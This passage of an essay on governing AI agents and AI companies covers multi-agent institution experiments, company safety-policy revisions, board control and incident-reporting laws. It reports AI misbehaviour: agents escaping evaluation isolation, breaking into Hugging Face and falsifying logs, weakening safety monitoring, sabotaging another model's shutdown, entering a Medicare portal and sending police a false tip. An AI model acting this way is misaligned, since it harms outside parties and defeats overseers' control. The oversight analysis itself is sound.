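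The fixed rules went from best to worst when the multiplier fell because they still required everyone to contribute. The groups that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adapt. A new search at the lower multiplier would presumably have found different rules too, so the experiment is better evidence for making rules revisable than for letting groups write their own.

The scores need some caution. Groups with fixed rules scored no lower at 0.75 than at 1.5, but the other groups' scores rose past theirs. The paper describes productivity in this game as use of the pool, which should fall when players sensibly keep their tokens, so it is hard to know what the rising scores mean. In the grid game, the best groups' productivity of 0.916 accounts for their entire score of 0.458, so survival added nothing. This is what one would expect if the program eliminates one of six AI agents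 every ten turns for 80 turns. A society can therefore count as "stable" by this measure even when all its agents are dead.

In 30 runs across the three games, no group that wrote its own rules proposed paying to punish free riders. Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. The evidence for this is thin, since only ten of the 30 runs were public goods games, and all of them used the same language model. People in similar laboratory games often pay to punish. One group also wrote a rule setting a "5% penalty for contributions below threshold", which most people would call a punishment. The weakness of this rule was that nobody had the job of collecting the penalty.

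### Laws for a fishery

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes an experiment in which laws are enforced automatically. Five AI agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish a round and must leave the game permanently if it runs out of fish and savings.

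After fishing, the AI agents can discuss problems and propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member. The system tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round.

Rehm varied how many fish the lake could support, used eight language models from four companies, and ran each combination of lake and rules 40 times. The table shows how often a group reached the end without anyone starving.

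| Lake | Fish available per round without shrinking the stock | Fish needed by five | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough over the whole game | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severe scarcity | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, 30 of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, compared with 21 of those without. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes a gap like this more likely to turn up by chance in at least one of them, and the corrected figure is 21 percent. Laws may well have helped these groups, but the experiment cannot establish that they did.

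Under severe scarcity the lake can feed exactly four, so a group could survive by expelling one member early, because the measure does not count expelled members as having starved. But only one group in 40 survived. It passed a law that expelled four members, including the law's author, which left at most one.

The AI agents often proposed expulsion. Of the 2,171 proposals across the three lakes, 17 percent were laws whose preview named somebody to expel, making this the second most common type. Voters passed only 1.6 percent of these proposals. Most of them were also far more drastic than necessary. Under severe scarcity, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two people.

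Rehm also tried three changes to the severe lake. Letting one AI agent enact laws on its own raised the success rate to 15 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Letting the models reason at length before deciding raised it to 27.5 percent, and all 11 successful groups had expelled somebody. Adding a shared reserve of 100 fish led to the same rate, but ten of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five members. Groups still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, so it helped only because they could also agree on how to use it.

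### How a ballot can decide the result

The votes on expulsion depended heavily on how the system presented the law. In a separate test, Rehm took one law from the earlier games and changed when it would expel somebody. When the expulsion was immediate and the preview named who would be expelled, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the expulsion was set for a later round, so that the preview showed no effect yet, 55 percent of votes were in favour.

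On the deferred ballots, two-thirds of voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Showing them the full code did not close the gap. Stating who would be removed later lowered approval from 55 to 33 percent. In a further test, an immediate expulsion that didn't name the victim got 15 percent approval, so delay mattered more than anonymity.

Adding a sentence to the ballot could change votes even more. Under severe scarcity, AI agents approved their own expulsion 91 percent of the time after reading a reminder of their duty to the community, but only 2.5 percent of the time after reading a note about acting in their own interest. Telling voters that an expulsion required a documented violation and a prior warning lowered support for expelling somebody else by 28 points, while telling them that the expelled member would die lowered it by only 10.

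Whoever writes the preview could therefore decide the outcome of a vote without having a vote or changing a rule. DAOs have a similar weakness. BonkDAO's attacker hid the purpose of a proposal behind a misleading description, but in Rehm's test an accurate ballot was enough to sway the vote. An honest human overseer could use this to steer the group, and so could anyone else able to edit the text.

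In the fishery experiment, Rehm did not let the AI agents change the voting rules. The experiment is therefore closer to an ordinary parliament than to Suber's game Nomic, and it provides no evidence about what AI agents would do with an amendment rule. NomicLaw, a 2025 experiment, had AI agents propose and vote on rules but did not put the rules into effect.

### Teams that reorganise themselves

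In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) gave AI agents more power over their own organisation. Teams of agents searched the web, analysed software and answered questions about documents. Between batches of tasks, a team could add or remove roles, rewrite its members' instructions and revise its constitution. In some teams everyone reviewed these changes, in others the chair decided alone, and in others members competed to become chair.

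Letting a team change itself rarely helped on its own. With a suitable structure, the best teams scored up to 25 percentage points higher than a strong AI agent that had learned alone. In successful teams, authority moved to the most capable member and most of the others stopped contributing. This resembles the concentration of power Michels described in political parties, although his party leaders kept power partly because members could not replace them, while these leaders were better at the task. Concentrating authority in this way is good for performance, but it leaves fewer members able to notice when the leader is wrong.

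The only outside check was an automatic test. The old and new versions of a team each attempted the same 20 problems, and the program cancelled the changes if the new version did clearly worse. Hwang and colleagues made the test lenient because results vary from run to run. For example, if the old version solved 10 problems, the program cancelled the changes only if the new one solved 8 or fewer.

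This test could let a team get steadily worse. A team that fell from 10 to 9 would pass, and the next version would be compared with that weaker team. The team could then fall to 8, 7 and 6 without failing, losing 40 percent of its original performance over four rounds of changes. Comparing every new version with the original team as well would prevent this. The test also measures only correct answers, so a change that made a team ignore outside instructions would pass if the team still solved the problems.

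### Should AI agents work in institutions?

Some writers on AI safety have suggested organising AI agents as Weber described a bureaucracy, with narrow duties, certified training and a hierarchy that gives them more authority as they prove themselves. Such rigidity often harms human organisations, but people might accept less flexibility from machines in return for more control. Critics reply that bureaucracies are notorious for meeting targets while neglecting their purpose, and that bureaucratic structure is unlikely to restrain a more capable AI system because it failed to restrain Robert Moses.

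Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that researchers who study one AI agent at a time will miss some of what agents do in groups. The paper opens with an example from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation.

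He proposes seven principles, drawn mostly from research on human institutions, and applies them to AI agents that do science. To publish a paper, an AI agent should have to review other papers. Reviewers should come from different operators and, if possible, different models, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Editors should have to justify their decisions, and authors should be able to appeal. Humans should set the research goals, decide which risks are acceptable, and revise any rules that have unexpected effects.

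Törnberg has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that puts five of the principles into practice. Software can read its rules, and a public log records what everyone does. The paper gives no results from MoltJournal and presents the principles as ideas to test.

The experiments support the claim that institutions matter. The same model did far better in the grid game under different rules, and a shared reserve saved fishery groups that would otherwise have starved. The large effect of due process in Rehm's ballots also suggests that AI agents respond to procedures that people developed for one another.

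The results are less encouraging about copying human institutions directly. Majority voting failed in the fishery when the group most needed a painful decision. The groups in the public goods game wrote sensible rules with no means of enforcing them. Rules that worked very well in one situation became harmful when the multiplier changed, so designers would need to notice such changes quickly. Human agencies struggle with the same control loop, but AI agents may act much faster.

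### Nobody tried to change the group's course

Törnberg recommends measuring what a group can do separately from whether it stays within the goals and limits that people have set. The experiments mostly measured only what the groups could do. No human authority outside a group tried to change its course while it was running. The Overseer in the grid and public goods games was an automatic rule that eliminated players. The fishery had a program that rejected invalid laws, and the self-changing teams had a performance test.

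A group could easily adapt well but be hard to control, or the reverse. Groups with the fixed constitution in the public goods game kept contributing when it hurt them. That could make them easy to control if a person can rewrite the constitution and they follow the new version as faithfully, but dangerous if nobody can rewrite it in time. The groups in the fishery adapted on their own, but they also rejected laws that would have cost them their places, and they might treat an overseer's order the same way.

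Rehm cites some evidence about resistance from a different kind of experiment, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues. In that study, AI models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model, even though the shutdown would not have harmed the models that intervened. The study did not involve a group with its own laws, and such laws might restrain this behaviour or organise it.

A direct test of human control would not be difficult to add to the fishery game. Halfway through, a human manager with the right to set the group's goals could order it to leave more fish in the lake, at some loss to every member. Researchers could count how many rounds pass before the catch falls, and see whether the AI agents vote for laws that weaken the order or the manager's powers. They could compare groups with fixed rules, groups that can amend ordinary laws, and groups that can also amend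 the rule that gives the manager authority. If the groups that fed themselves best were also the slowest to obey, success scores like those in these experiments would be a poor guide to which institutions are safe to use.

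## How AI companies change their own rules

Most of the people who could redirect an AI system work for the company that developed it. AI companies are themselves institutions with revisable rules. They publish many of these rules and often keep the old versions online, so outsiders can check what changed and when.

### Rules for models and rules for companies

Some of the rules describe how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude. The first version, published in May 2023, was a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A much longer version from January 2026 also explains the reasons for the rules. OpenAI first published a similar document, the Model Spec, in May 2024.

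AI companies use their written rules in training, for example by having a model grade answers against them. Amending the rules has no effect until the company trains a model on the new version, and even then the model may not follow them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring without being asked to.

Other rules restrain the company through what Anthropic (2026) describes as "if-then" commitments. If a model can do something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards in place. For example, a model that could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needs filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with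 its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

The two kinds of rule depend on each other. Anthropic's rules forbid its models to resist being shut down, but that rule helps only if somebody at the company has the authority and a reason to shut one down. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call this the right rule for the machine but ask "who holds the switch, and who decides to use it?"

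### Who can amend them

| Document | Who can change it | Notice before a change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | None promised |
| Model Spec | OpenAI | None promised |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting a trust | Publication by the day the change takes effect |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership, whose decisions the board can reverse | None promised |
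| Frontier Safety Framework | Google | None promised |

Outsiders can criticise any of these documents but cannot block a change. OpenAI has gone a little further by surveying about 1,000 people in 2025 and changing parts of the Model Spec in response.

Anthropic has the most detailed amendment rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. But Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Even online organisations that vote on their own code usually wait a day or more before a change takes effect.

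When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can compare versions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026) had gone through the differences in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. Outside readers can warn about a bad change, but the company decides whether to respond.

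A company could give outsiders a more formal role, but it might also take that role away. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, set up in 2020 to rule on the company's content decisions. The board eventually received more than $200 million in funding. It could review decisions made under the platform's rules, but Mark Zuckerberg kept the power to change them. In January 2025 he ended fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

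### Microsoft AI's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft and gave the public six weeks to comment, a process closer to how American agencies make rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, described it as a kind of constitution, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

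Rosenbacke and colleagues list four main constraints in Microsoft's draft rules for its AI models. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand the scope of its work without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, points out that the draft appeared while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development. Rules for models do not address how quickly AI should be developed, because a model could obey all four constraints while its developer released it too early.

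Asking for comments before the rules apply is an improvement on publishing them the day they take effect. But Microsoft can ignore every comment it receives, while an American agency that ignores serious objections to a proposed rule risks losing in court. The company could show that the consultation mattered by publishing the comments and explaining which ones led to changes in the text.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

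Anthropic revised its policy four times in the first 29 months and four more in the next four and a half months. The table shows the main changes listed in the Anthropic changelog and in Williams and Freund's analysis.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; some specific testing requirements |
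| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, which also cover some internal models; public safety goals | The implied promise to pause; a commitment to stronger security; the lower threshold for automating AI research |
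| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose that a report leaves something out | Complete reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

Some of the early changes look like ordinary learning. In the first year under its own rules, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. A careful test twice a year may well be more informative than a hurried one every quarter, even if doubling the interval seems a generous response to a three-day delay.

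The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its filters. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement eight days before it first applied that security standard to a model and would have had to meet the requirement.

Version 3.0 changed much more. The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring it: tests had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Laboratory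 trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. The benefits office's audit also came late, but AI models change faster than what that audit measured.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Critch describes the same trap in his example of two companies that each drop human review because the other might. Anthropic therefore turned its strictest requirements, including security strong enough to stop theft by most states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

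The policy always had an exception for competition, and that exception grew over time. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, the weaker commitments are the default, and Anthropic promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors also have strong safeguards.

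Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite because they feared that it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and that other companies would use it as an excuse. They came to view it more favourably because they had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

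Anthropic also changed its threshold for automating AI research at a convenient time. On 10 February 2026, it said that its newest model could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, roughly a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 clarified that AI does not cross this threshold merely by preventing a slowdown, for example by keeping the pace constant when it would otherwise have halved. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the February model, even though the old policy did not yet require one.

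### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a "beta" version from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer requirements for reducing them. The new version rates a model's capabilities as "high" or "critical" and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

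OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its safety framework and said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and the Model Spec. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. If both companies were learning, they drew opposite lessons, though their models and products also differ.

The most controversial addition to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company, according to The Decoder, to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise. Fortune (2025) reports that the update divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found the new version clearer and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the review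 concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely states how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. A new monitoring system must raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms was false, they are expected to stop the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

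These measures are expensive, and OpenAI introduced them before rewriting the framework. Most of the existing text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September the company still used the framework to rate Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls the first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. The company's practice has therefore changed faster than its published rules, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which new measures are permanent.

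It is also unclear who looks after OpenAI's framework. The beta version gave this job to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a credible answer to who can stop a system should include a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's August account meets most of this standard, with dates, time limits and an actual pause, but it does not name the person who decided.

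### Could OpenAI's board remove its chief executive?

A safety framework's strength depends on the people who can make managers follow it. In 2023 OpenAI's formal structure looked unusually strong, because the board of a non-profit controlled the company and had a duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

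Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted less than five days. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have cost them a lot of money. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

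Nobody disputed the legal right of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, but the board could not enforce the dismissal because it depended on employees who could leave and an investor willing to hire them. The board weakened its position further by giving almost no explanation and having no lasting successor ready. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its powers, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board can be unable to enforce a formal power, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive over a clearly dangerous model.

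In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It abandoned that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model.

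The foundation's right to remove company directors may be no easier to use than the old board's right to dismiss Altman. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, so the foundation would mostly have had to remove its own board members. The committee's power to stop a release is narrower but probably easier to use, since employees are less likely to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive. OpenAI's account of the August 2026 slowdown doesn't mention the committee, so it doesn't show whether the committee was involved.

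Anthropic's trust, which is supposed to counterbalance the company's shareholders, has not faced a comparable test. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

If AI takes over most of the research at these companies, employees' threats to leave will matter less. A board could then dismiss a chief executive more easily, but a chief executive could also ignore employees who objected to something dangerous.

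### Learning or competitive pressure?

Companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone knew how to test for most of the dangers they covered, so a framework that never changed would be more worrying than one that did. Some revisions also put companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI delayed its own research in August 2026, although its competitors had not agreed to do the same. In April 2026, two months after dropping the implied promise to pause, Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 partners instead of releasing it generally, according to Stanger. A company that gave up safety whenever it interfered with sales would probably not have made either decision.

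In revising its rules, Anthropic has mostly added duties to report and explain, which are fairly easy to meet, and has most weakened the promises that could have stopped it from training or selling a model. It is also under clear commercial pressure. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it agreed to buy computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A long pause would be very hard to reconcile with commitments of that size.

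Competitive pressure explains the change to Anthropic's implied promise to pause better than learning does, and the company's own account largely supports this. The company arguably learned that it could not sustain its promise alone, but that lesson was about its competitors, not the danger of its models. Learning better explains most of the changes to testing methods.

When a company relaxes a rule just before it applies, the timing does not show why. The company may be avoiding the burden of compliance, or it may have understood the rule properly only when it had to carry it out. A change in competitive pressure without a change in the evidence about danger would be more informative. This could happen if all the leading companies had to meet the same strict security standard, or if one company gained a clear lead. A company that had dropped a commitment because of competition should then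 be willing to restore it, while one that had dropped it because the safeguard was useless should leave it out and be able to show why.

Anthropic has made a prediction about its own behavior that outsiders can use to test its explanation for the 2026 rewrite. It promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If that situation arises and Anthropic delays, its explanation will be much more convincing. If it revises the promise first, outsiders will have good reason to think that competition was only part of the reason for the 2026 rewrite. The test's weakness is that Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead, so an independent reviewer would need access to the same evidence.

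## Laws and public participation as means of controlling AI

A law can give outsiders the right to see the evidence behind an AI company's decisions. It can also let a regulator order changes and punish a company that doesn't make them. The public's control under such a law depends first on how soon anyone outside the company learns that something has gone wrong.

### Twelve weeks before anyone outside knew

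On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The prime minister still said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

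| What was happening | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 18 June to mid-August | About 58 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | Mid-August to 10 September | About 26 |
| The agency had the email but had not asked OpenAI for details | 10 to 22 September | 12 |

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The government was responsible for the last 12 days. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September, but took four more days to tell the country's cybersecurity agency.

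On 18 July, a month after the Medicare breach, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

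Both companies were running the models themselves, so nobody was better placed to notice. Even a visible warning may not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in May OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the AI agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

California and New York have both set deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that this period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably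 believe that one has. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Suppose that both deadlines had covered the Medicare breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 15 August. It would have had to report by 30 August under California's rule, cutting the total delay from 84 days to 73, or by 18 August under New York's, cutting it to 61. Even the stricter deadline would have removed only about a quarter of the delay, because both deadlines run from when the company notices a problem. A company that checks its records less often therefore has more time before it must report.

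In fact, the deadlines would probably not have applied at all. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

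A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists much the same four kinds of incident for New York. Reading a statistics portal and sending a false tip do not seem to fit any of them. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer, since the AI agents also falsified their activity logs, but lawyers could dispute whether the falsification materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

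Even if the law had applied, Australia might have heard nothing, because the law does not mention foreign governments or require anyone to tell the victim. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

The public will learn even less, because both states exempt these reports from their freedom-of-information laws. California will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident. But publicity was unusually useful in 2026. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which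 Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California.

Twelve weeks is also a long time in this industry. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace the company would release at least five more in twelve weeks. A regulator that hears about a problem so late may correct a model that most customers have stopped using, like the minister who keeps adjusting her rules to fit old figures. But not every release is a big advance, and old models remain in use. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was about nine months old when it sent the tip.

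### Europe's first use of its powers

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator power over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

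American penalties are far smaller than European ones. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, while $1 million is 0.002 percent of revenue. A fine that small can embarrass a company, but it will hardly affect its decision whether to delay a valuable model.

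The Commission first used its powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office sent the formal requests after finding the documents the companies had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers and could open formal investigations in December or January.

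The companies disclosed these incidents in July, so more than four months have passed without a formal investigation. That is slow compared with AI development but fairly ordinary for a regulator, which has to gather evidence that will hold up in court. The questions may already have had some effect, as the threat of a congressional hearing can.

A bigger problem is that the AI Act exempts research. Both companies' models broke into outside systems during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over the incidents. Officials could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment on an isolated computer, but much less once an AI agent is inside somebody else's system, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale.

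### Audits, bans and a waiting period

Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois will instead require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit has the same weakness here as at the imaginary benefits office. If a company releases a model every two weeks, each audit will cover about 26 models, most of them already replaced. The auditor could more usefully check things that change slowly, such as whether the company searches its records for incidents and reports what it finds.

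Who pays the evaluators also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions while Andersen approved its books, and both firms collapsed. They suggest paying AI evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to, so that no developer can punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract.

California and New York have also made companies' own safety frameworks legally enforceable. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. But the company can still amend the framework, so it can weaken a commitment it is about to break. California's SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, which at least lets critics and journalists test its reasons.

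A few members of the US Congress want much stronger rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. An article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

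Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take many Republican votes. A federal law could also reduce control over AI if it set a weak national standard that replaced stricter state rules. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

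In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules stricter than the state laws but short of a ban. He would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

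The two incidents of summer 2026 suggest this wait could be too short. After 60 days, neither the Australian government nor the Philadelphia police had heard anything. By day 90 both had, but they had less than ten days left to react. A waiting period would work much better if companies detected problems faster. It also needs somebody who can extend it when the answers are bad, so the power to block training may be the more important part of the plan.

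David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge has some basis, because the head of a leading company is proposing rules for his own industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour more oversight, accept that large companies can bear its fixed costs most easily. But a compulsory wait is hardest on whoever is ahead, because rivals can use the time to catch up. The strength of Sacks's case depends on who decides when a model counts as "much stronger". He would have a good case if Anthropic and its competitors could decide for themselves, but a weak one if a public body decided using published criteria.

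### What happened when companies asked the public

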